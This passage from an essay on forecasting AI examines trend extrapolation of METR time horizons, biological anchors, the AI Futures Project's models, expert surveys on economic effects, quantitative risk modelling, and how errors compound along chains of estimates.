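The superforecasters' median for the end of 2026 was only six minutes longer than the experts', but they expected eight-hour tasks in 2028, while the experts expected them in 2030. By a rough calculation, the medians imply doubling times after 2026 of at least 10 months for superforecasters, 29 for experts and 85 for the public. Scoring the 2026 forecasts wouldn't reveal which group was right about later years, because the groups agreed about 2026.

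The further away the target, the more the slope matters. The next table again starts from 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026.

| 80% time horizon | Doublings needed | Four-month doubling | Seven-month doubling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 2.4 | February 2027 | September 2027 | 7 months |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 4.7 | November 2027 | January 2029 | 14 months |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 6.8 | July 2028 | April 2030 | 20 months |
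| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 10.4 | October 2029 | May 2032 | 31 months |

Doubling the starting value *h*₀ moves every date in a column earlier by one doubling time, whether the target is a day's work or a year's, so an error in *h*₀ shifts all the dates equally. An error in the slope shifts a date further with each doubling needed to reach the target.

It would help to ask panellists what doubling time they expect in 2027 and in 2028, and how likely they think a sharp slowdown is. Suppose they give a 30% chance that growth slows so much after 2026 that eight-hour tasks arrive around 2030, and otherwise accept the trend. The combined forecast then has its median in the summer of 2027, with a 30% chance of a wait until about 2030. Averaging the trend's date with the experts' would instead give late 2028, when hardly anyone expects the milestone to arrive, and would hide the reason for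 the disagreement.

### A straight line that worked

Extrapolation did better at predicting when AI systems would forecast as well as superforecasters. In October 2025 Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, fitted a straight line to the best Brier scores on ForecastBench, adjusted for question difficulty. GPT-4 had scored 0.131 and GPT-4.5 had scored 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. Language models were improving by about 0.016 a year.

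| Questions | Projected date of parity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | November 2026 | December 2025 – January 2028 |
| Dataset questions | June 2026 | November 2025 – April 2027 |
| Market questions | March 2026 | March 2025 – December 2028 |

The Forecasting Research Institute reported likely parity in July 2026, four months before the central date and well inside the interval. Good Judgment disputes the comparison because the superforecasters' scores date from 2024, but Bastani and colleagues were extrapolating towards those same scores, so the objection hardly affects the test of their extrapolation. For comparison, they cite Tyler Cowen's guess of one to two years, which was right, and Nate Silver's of 10 to 15 years, which was too long.

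This was an easy case for extrapolating a line. Bastani and colleagues note that the gap was only 0.02, smaller than the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and the interval was more than two years wide. The result still depended on where the line started. Dividing the gap by the yearly improvement gives 15 months, and counting from GPT-4.5's release in February 2025 puts parity in May 2026, six months earlier than the fitted line does. Oddly, the date for all questions is also later than the date for either kind of question alone, probably because a different model led on each kind and no model had yet combined their strengths.

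The forecast date may also have been right partly for the wrong reason. Most of the models used to fit the trend line had basic prompts and no access to news. Cassi AI's leading system could search for news, which Bastani and colleagues had expected to improve accuracy. A forecast based on the trend in the best available system can turn out right because of such improvements, even if nobody identified them in advance. The trend would not have helped anyone predict the accuracy of a single model without tools.

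### Biological anchors

A causal model estimates what a capability requires and when developers will meet those requirements. The best-known early example is the biological anchors report that Cotra drafted in 2020. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, using several biological quantities as anchors. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, about 10²⁴ operations, and the highest was that of all animal brains over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. Cotra weighted the anchors by judgment and projected when a developer could afford enough computation. The median date was around 2050.

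In simplified form, if the requirement is *G* powers of ten beyond current systems, the wait is

*G* / (*s* + *p* + *a*) years,

where *s*, *p* and *a* are the yearly growth, also in powers of ten, of spending, computation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. The model is a trend extrapolation with its slope split into three parts, and an error in any of them changes the date.

The worst error was in *a*. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. The main study available at the time, on image recognition, had found a halving every 16 months, and later research on language models found one roughly every eight months. For a gap of 12 powers of ten, with spending and hardware together closing 0.3 powers of ten a year, the wait is 29 years if algorithms halve the requirement every 2.5 years and 16 years if they halve it every eight months.

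Some critics suspect that the date depended more on what sounded respectable in 2020 than on the model. In 2022, Cotra moved the median to about 2040 and attributed most of the change to further thought and discussion rather than to events, which fits that suspicion. But Cotra had almost no research on algorithmic progress to work from, and even the 16-month figure would have given too late a date. The model had enough adjustable parts that outsiders can't tell an honest mistake from an unconscious preference, which is a good reason to settle the inputs before seeing the date they produce.

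### The AI Futures Project's models

The AI Futures Project published its first timelines model with the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. One part of it extended METR's time horizons, in some simulations along a curve that grows faster than an exponential because each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *d*₁ and each later one takes a fraction *r* of the previous one, infinitely many doublings take only

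*d*₁ / (1 − *r*).

With *r* = 0.9 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

In June 2025 titotal published a long critique of the model, and this curve was one of its main targets. The starting time horizon has little effect on the result. Going from 15 minutes to a working month takes 28 months on the curve above. Starting a thousand times lower, at about one second, adds only 11 months, whereas it would add 45 on an ordinary exponential. METR's measurements therefore contribute little to the forecast, though they seem to support it. The forecast depends mostly on the 10% figure, which the forecasters chose by judgment.

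The forecasters corrected some mistakes but defended the general shape of the curve. If AI systems eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, the time horizon becomes infinite at some finite date, which exponential growth can't achieve. Growth must therefore become faster than exponential at some point, but this doesn't show that it had already begun to in 2025, or that 10% is the right figure.

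The curve was too early by months rather than years, although the early results fell below it. One reader in tdo's thread pointed out that a published version projected an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had just reached 25 minutes. The record was still only 1.5 hours the following April, but it then rose to 3 hours 6 minutes. That is 2.9 doublings in the nine months after GPT-5, or one every 3.1 months, which is faster than any rate in the first table, though METR changed its set of tasks in between.

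In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with one that simulates AI research itself. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that one of its researchers then published a simplified version. Its core is an equation for algorithmic efficiency *S*:

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1 − β) × (*L*/(1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ.

*L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is computing power and *f* is the share of research that AI has automated. Automating half the work has the same effect as doubling the staff, and automating 90% is equivalent to multiplying it by ten. The exponent α is below 1 because extra researchers still have to wait for experiments to run. If α is 0.5, doubling the pace of progress requires *f* = 75%. As *S* and *C* grow, *f* rises along an S-curve, which speeds up progress further. The exponent β determines how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

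This explains better than a fixed 10% why the trend might bend. It also moves the judgment into α, β and *f*, where few readers will look for it. There is little direct evidence on α or β, and none yet on how *f* behaves close to 100%.

The forecasters then adjust the models' output. The first model gave December 2028 for an AI that could fully replace human programmers, but Eli Lifland's median was 2030. With the second model, Lifland moved a similar milestone from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown flaws in the model and a possible shortage of data. In 2026 the group moved its forecasts earlier, and by autumn it expected AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027. If that is right, the models' original dates were already too late, and the adjustments increased the error. Unknown flaws are a good reason to widen a forecast but a weaker reason to move its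 median, because a flaw could make the forecast too early or too late.

Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to test influential models of this kind by challenging their main assumptions, publishing how the results change with each input, and comparing predictions with outcomes. Forecasters could make these tests easier by publishing the unadjusted output beside the adjusted one and labelling each input as measured, fitted or set by judgment.

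A forecast can depend heavily on one uncertain input, such as the speed-up from automated research. If the 80% time horizon is five hours in November 2026 and doubles every 4.3 months, it would reach month-long tasks in September 2028. METR estimated a speed-up factor for Anthropic of anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If time horizons everywhere grew faster by that factor, month-long tasks would arrive in April 2028 at the low end of the range and around July 2027 at the high end.

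## Forecasting effects on the economy and society

If AI systems can do month-long software tasks by 2028, the economy will still take time to change. Firms first have to buy the systems and reorganise work around them, regulators may restrict their use, and workers will respond. A trend line of AI capabilities can't show how long all this takes. The data on economic effects also cover only a short period. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, finds that AI's effects on employment and productivity have been small so far. Extending that trend would predict small effects in the future, however much AI improves.

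Government policy can affect the economy as much as AI progress does, so forecasts need to account for both. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute estimated that a universal basic income of $1,000 a month would lower US labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) by about 2 percentage points in 2030. This effect is almost as large as the 2.2-point gap between their forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress.

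Forecasters usually break such a problem into a chain of links, using data for some and expert judgment for others.

| Link | Main source |
|---|---|
| What AI systems can do | Benchmark trends, adjusted by experts |
| How much work firms give them | Surveys of firms and workers |
| How much time or money this saves | Experiments and company records |
| What happens to output, jobs and pay | Economic models with some inputs from experts |
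| How governments and workers respond | Mostly expert judgment |

A shorter version asks experts for the final effect under several scenarios of AI progress, which leaves the middle links to their judgment.

### Growth under three scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute took this approach in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants spent an average of eight hours on the survey. Only 3% of the experts invited completed it, and just two of the 69 economists came from the study's list of well-known economists. Those who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. The institute weighted the economists' answers by experience and region, which made little difference to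 most results.

The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios were much like LEAP's. They described what AI could do by the end of 2030, not how widely people would use it. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. Under rapid progress, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Participants gave the probability of each scenario and forecast the economy under each one and overall. The table shows the economists' average probabilities and median forecasts.

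| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | – |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Yearly growth in output per hour, to 2030 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 10.1% |

If a person's answers are consistent, their overall expectation equals the sum of each scenario's probability times the forecast under that scenario. For GDP growth, the economists' figures give

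0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% = 2.47%,

which matches their overall forecast of 2.5%. The same sum gives 2.4% for output per hour, where the economists said 2.0%, and 12.6% for assisted work hours, where they said 10.1%. Medians don't have to add up as averages do, and people round their answers, so these gaps don't prove that any individual was inconsistent. The organisers did check each participant's answers for inconsistencies and invited people to correct them. Showing participants the sum of their own answers while they work would be a simple addition.

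Readers can also substitute their own probabilities in the sum. Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress, so a reader might raise the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 28% and lower the chance of slow progress by the same amount. Expected growth then rises only from 2.47% to 2.65%. This fits the answers LEAP's panel gave to similar questions in February 2026. Its members thought rapid progress was more likely than this survey's participants did, but their economic forecasts were nearly the same.

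The economists' growth forecast was higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute used for comparison. They also expected total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and capital don't explain, to grow by 1.2% a year, or 2.0% if AI progressed rapidly. The most recent figure was about 1%. In their written reasons, they most often mentioned that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also cited an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

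Timing partly explains why the growth forecast was only 3.3% for a world where machines outperform people at most tasks. The scenarios describe the end of 2030, but the growth forecast covers the five years before it, so AI would reach those abilities only after most of the period had passed. The economists' forecast for 2045–2049 is a better guide to the effect they expect from such machines, and it was only 3.5%, compared with the AI experts' median of 5.3%. The survey displayed historical data prominently, which the organisers acknowledge may have kept forecasts too close to the past.

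For 2050, the economists forecast a labour force participation rate of 59.2% after slow AI progress and 55.0% after rapid progress, compared with 62% in February 2026. The 4.2-point gap is about 11 million people in today's population, which the organisers round to 10 million jobs lost to AI. But because the gap is between two conditional forecasts, it also includes the effects of anything else that would differ between the two scenarios, such as new welfare policies.

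*Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) reports that about 80% of each group in the institute's spring 2026 survey thought the end of 2030 would look a lot like 2026.

### Disagreement about AI or about its effects

Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this by splitting the variance of the economists' forecasts into four parts. The table gives the split for GDP growth to 2030.

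| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

The second and fourth rows measure disagreement, 98% of which is about growth within a scenario. For labour force participation in 2050, disagreement within scenarios accounts for 39.7% of all variation and disagreement about AI progress for only 0.2%. These figures contradict Cunningham's claim about economists.

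The organisers note that people may have pictured rapid progress differently, for example with better or worse robots, which the calculation would count as disagreement about economics. They think the effect was small because the written reasons showed broadly similar interpretations. They also dropped between 11% and 21% of the economists' fitted distributions, depending on the question, because those answers implied impossible variances.

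A more basic reason for the result is that these economists thought rapid progress would add only 1.3 percentage points to growth compared with slow progress, so the probability they gave it had little effect on their growth forecasts. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it at least 20%. Raising the probability from 6.7% to 20%, and lowering that of slow progress by the same amount, adds 0.17 points to expected growth. If they had expected rapid progress to bring growth of 15%, the same change would have added 1.7 points, and disagreement about AI would have mattered a great deal. The finding may therefore not hold among people who expect AI to transform the economy.

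Better capability forecasts would do little to narrow the economic forecasts from a panel like this one. It would help more to ask the economists about the steps between AI capabilities and economic effects, such as how long firms take to adopt a new system and how much of the time saved becomes extra output.

### From benchmark scores to harm

Some effects on society are harmful events rather than gradual changes. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate how often such events will happen and how much damage they will do. They developed the method for cyberattacks and hope to extend it to other kinds of misuse and to loss of control over AI. They make no claim that it works for diffuse effects such as disruption of the labour market. In simplified form,

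*yearly harm* = *actors* × *attempts per actor* × *chance of success* × *damage per success*.

The modellers first choose a few scenarios to represent a class of risk. For cyberattacks, their categories of attacker, target and method gave 560 combinations, which they narrowed down based on past incidents, plausibility and how AI could help. They then divide each scenario into steps that an expert can estimate, and use historical rates to estimate every quantity as if nobody had AI. This baseline lets them calculate how much harm AI adds.

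Next they link each quantity to a benchmark whose tasks they can rank by difficulty. They choose about five tasks, from easy to hard. For each one, experts imagine an AI system that can reliably solve that task but usually fails at anything harder, and estimate what the quantity would be if people had access to that system. The experts follow the IDEA protocol. In an invented example, a step has a 20% chance of success without AI, 30% with a system that solves the third task and 40% with one that solves the fourth. A system halfway between the two would give a 35% chance. When a new AI system appears, the modellers can use its benchmark score to update the risk estimate without calling the experts back.

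To combine the steps, the modellers multiply the probabilities of all the steps that an attempt requires. If there are two independent routes to the same goal, with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

If two independent routes have chances of 30% and 40%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 58%. A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from curves fitted to that expert's answers, and calculates the harm. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of harm, so the modellers can say, for example, that "there is a 90% chance that expected yearly damage exceeds $1 billion". Because each draw uses a single expert, the result is a linear pool, and an expert who is pessimistic about every step remains so throughout the calculation.

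The distribution shows how unsure the experts are about average harm, not how much harm varies from year to year, so a single disastrous year could fall far outside it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, enormous losses, and recommend modelling those separately. One scenario can also take up to a month of part-time work from experts, who are scarce. Murray and colleagues have tried using language models in place of the experts, but this has the validation problems described earlier.

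One of their checks would be useful in any chain of estimates. They gave an expert reviewer 12 baseline probabilities with written reasons, after secretly replacing three of them with false figures and reasons. The reviewer objected to all three. This is some evidence that a knowledgeable reviewer reads the numbers critically, though it comes from only one person.

### Limits of risk models

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe found that most of the difficulties with such models were in the links between steps and in the evidence for them. A model with ten quantities has 45 pairs that might be related. Most current models treat all the quantities as unrelated, even though an AI system that is good at one step is likely to be good at others. Estimating the relationships would require more judgments, and the uncertainty in those judgments could cancel the benefit.

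Most models also describe a fixed sequence of events, whereas defenders learn and attackers change tactics. Modellers can include these responses, but they would have to estimate many more uncertain numbers, so updating the models often may be more practical. The participants doubted that the field has enough people to keep up.

No set of scenarios covers everything that could go wrong, so the total risk across them is often best treated as a lower bound. That is enough to compare two safeguards but not to declare a system safe. Adding detail may not help, because it creates false precision when the data are poor. Benchmarks are better at measuring whether an AI system has an ability than at predicting how often people will use it to cause harm. Incidents are reported selectively, and the records rarely show what AI contributed. As AI use spreads, it will also become harder to observe what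 would happen without it.

Nobody can check these models against the catastrophes they concern, because those haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing how much each input changes the result, and building several models with different assumptions. Two models may give different estimates of the damage but identify the same safeguard as the one that would reduce it most. That shared result is useful, but it's weaker evidence if both models rely on the same experts. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people with a task, which would at least test individual steps.

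### How errors grow along a chain

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that AI causes lasting unemployment among office clerks by 2030, and breaks the question into four steps: AI can do most clerical tasks as cheaply and reliably as a person, most large employers use it for those tasks, those employers cut at least a quarter of their clerical jobs, and most of the people who lose these jobs are still out of work a year later. The forecaster gives each step a 50% chance, so the chance of all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

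If four steps are each estimated at 50%, their combined probability is about 6%. It would be 13% if each step should have been 60%, and 2.6% if each should have been 40%. An error of ten points at every step, which would be hard to notice in a single estimate, therefore changes the result by a factor of about two in either direction.

Errors that differ in direction partly cancel. If each of *n* estimates typically misses by a factor *f*, and the correlation between the errors (measured in proportion to the estimates) is ρ, the product typically misses by a factor of

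*f*^√(*n*(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)).

The table gives this factor when each estimate is typically 1.2 times too high or too low.

| Correlation between errors | Four steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 6.2 |

If the errors at each step in a forecast are unrelated, even ten steps are tolerable. But someone who underestimates AI will probably give answers that are too low on several steps at once, and in that case a longer chain makes the forecast much worse. An extra step is worthwhile only if it lets the forecaster use better data or a better expert.

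Dependence between the steps themselves can matter even more. Suppose AI progress will be either fast or slow, with equal probability. Each of the four steps has an 80% chance if it is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. Each step, considered alone, still has a 50% chance. But the chance of all four is now

½ × 0.8⁴ + ½ × 0.2⁴ = 21%,

more than three times the 6% that comes from treating them as unrelated. The forecaster can avoid this mistake by asking for each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. In this example the right answers are 50%, 68%, 76% and 79%, because every completed step makes fast progress more likely, and their product is 21%. Murray and colleagues word their questions about steps this way. They don't, however, connect the chance of success with the number of people who try, although easier success would presumably attract more of them.

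Forecasters can use the same formula and get very different results. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu and the pair Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel each multiplied the share of work that AI affects by the savings on that work, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that Acemoglu's version adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, while Aghion and Bunel's adds 0.5 to 1.3 points, or 7 to 19 times as much. Moderate differences in several inputs can produce a large gap, since doubling each of three inputs multiplies the answer by eight. Publishing the inputs separately, rather than only a growth forecast, lets readers see which one to dispute.

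### Growth models and the pace of institutions

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a growth model to calculate the effects that the institute's panel judged directly. In the model, AI automates a growing share of cognitive work, which raises productivity and forces displaced workers to look for other occupations. The model turns assumptions about AI's abilities and adoption into paths for output, wages and unemployment. The table uses the GDP projections from *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026), which start from about $31 trillion in January 2026. The last two columns follow from those figures.

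| Scenario | US GDP, January 2030 | Compared with no AI | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $33.56 trillion | – | 2.0% |
| Modest | $34.10 trillion | +1.6% | 2.4% |
| Substantial | $36.34 trillion | +8.3% | 4.1% |
| Extreme | $44.44 trillion | +32.4% | 9.4% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, economic growth reaches 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The economists in the institute's survey expected much smaller effects, even under rapid progress. Their forecasts imply that GDP after four years would be only about 5% larger than under slow progress.

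Korinek and colleagues don't forecast which of their scenarios will happen, so turning them into a forecast requires assigning each a probability. The economists in the survey gave probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0% to a different set of scenarios, but applying them here for illustration gives an expected GDP gain of 9.1%, half of it from the extreme scenario. When effects differ this much between scenarios, the forecast depends heavily on the probability of the least likely one, which is also the hardest to judge.

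Any single output of the model can mislead. In the extreme scenario, workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45.2%, but Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, points out that their total income in the model is almost the same as it would have been without AI, because 45.2% of an economy 1.324 times as large is 59.8% of the original. That total doesn't show how income is divided among workers, and many cognitive workers have lost their jobs in this scenario. According to Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, unemployment stays within its historical range until growth exceeds about twice its normal rate. Anthropic produced the model and sells AI, so it helps that readers can enter their own assumptions.

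Epoch AI's GATE model includes a feedback loop in which spending on chips and research lets AI automate more tasks, and the extra output funds more spending, so growth can speed up. The Forecasting Research Institute cites theoretical work in which automating both production and research makes growth accelerate in this way. It also cites an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that AI able to replace most human labour would have about a 50% chance of causing explosive growth by 2100.

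Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. A hospital can't use a better diagnostic system until it has changed its procedures, settled who is liable for mistakes and trained its staff.

The two views can fit into one model with different values for adoption. Suppose AI could raise GDP by 30% if everyone used it fully. If firms have made 10% of the necessary changes by 2030, the gain is about 3%, and if they have made 60%, it is about 18%. A growth modeller who assumes fast adoption and a sceptic who assumes slow adoption may agree about everything else. The dispute is whether capable AI also speeds up adoption, for example by writing the software that connects it to a company's records. If it does, the history of electricity is a poor guide, but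 if the delays come from law, trust and management, better AI will shorten them only a little. Experts in particular industries can probably judge this better than people who build AI.

### Links that data could settle

Adoption is the easiest link to check, because surveys measure it regularly. Todd estimates that AI assisted with 5.7% of work at the end of 2025. If this is comparable with the economists' measure, their median of 10.1% for 2030 requires growth of only 12% to 15% a year, depending on when in 2030 the measurement falls. Their median under rapid progress, 24.2%, requires 34% to 44% a year. Two more years of surveys should show which path adoption is closer to. Carollo and colleagues find that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, which is consistent with both quick diffusion and slow organisational change. Surveys would therefore be more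 useful if they recorded whether firms had reorganised any work, as well as counting hours.

Revenue is timely and hard to fake. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $100 billion a year, about 0.3% of US GDP, though some of it came from other countries. Revenue shows that customers expect to benefit, but not by how much. A firm may pay $1,000 for a system that saves it $10,000, or for one that it abandons a year later.

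Productivity is closer to the final effect but much harder to interpret. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year before. The economists had forecast growth of 2.0% a year under slow progress, 2.5% under moderate progress and 3.2% under rapid progress, so the latest figure is closest to the slow forecast, though one year is weak evidence. If growth typically differs from its trend by one point in any year, it takes about 16 years of data to distinguish 2.0% from 2.5% with reasonable confidence, but only three to distinguish 2.0% from 3.2%. A very large effect could therefore show up in national statistics soon, but a moderate one might not be confirmed until the 2040s. The statistics also don't show why growth changed. Carollo and colleagues think the recent rise in US productivity growth mostly reflects factors that predate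 generative AI.

Comparing firms or occupations is faster. The Forecasting Research Institute cites a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it wasn't related to whether the employer had adopted AI, so something else may have reduced hiring in those occupations. Data linking each firm's use of AI to its hiring could largely settle whether AI caused the fall, and the result would replace an expert's guess in the third step of the clerks example.

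The boom in AI investment makes GDP a poor measure of what AI does for its users. Building data centres adds to output now, whether or not the AI inside them makes anyone more productive, and output can fall if this spending drops. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists consider a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause of the next US recession, though most don't expect one soon. Forecasts that consider only how AI's abilities affect productivity leave this risk out. Forecasters can ask about investment separately, and companies' quarterly accounts will show within months whether spending has begun to fall.
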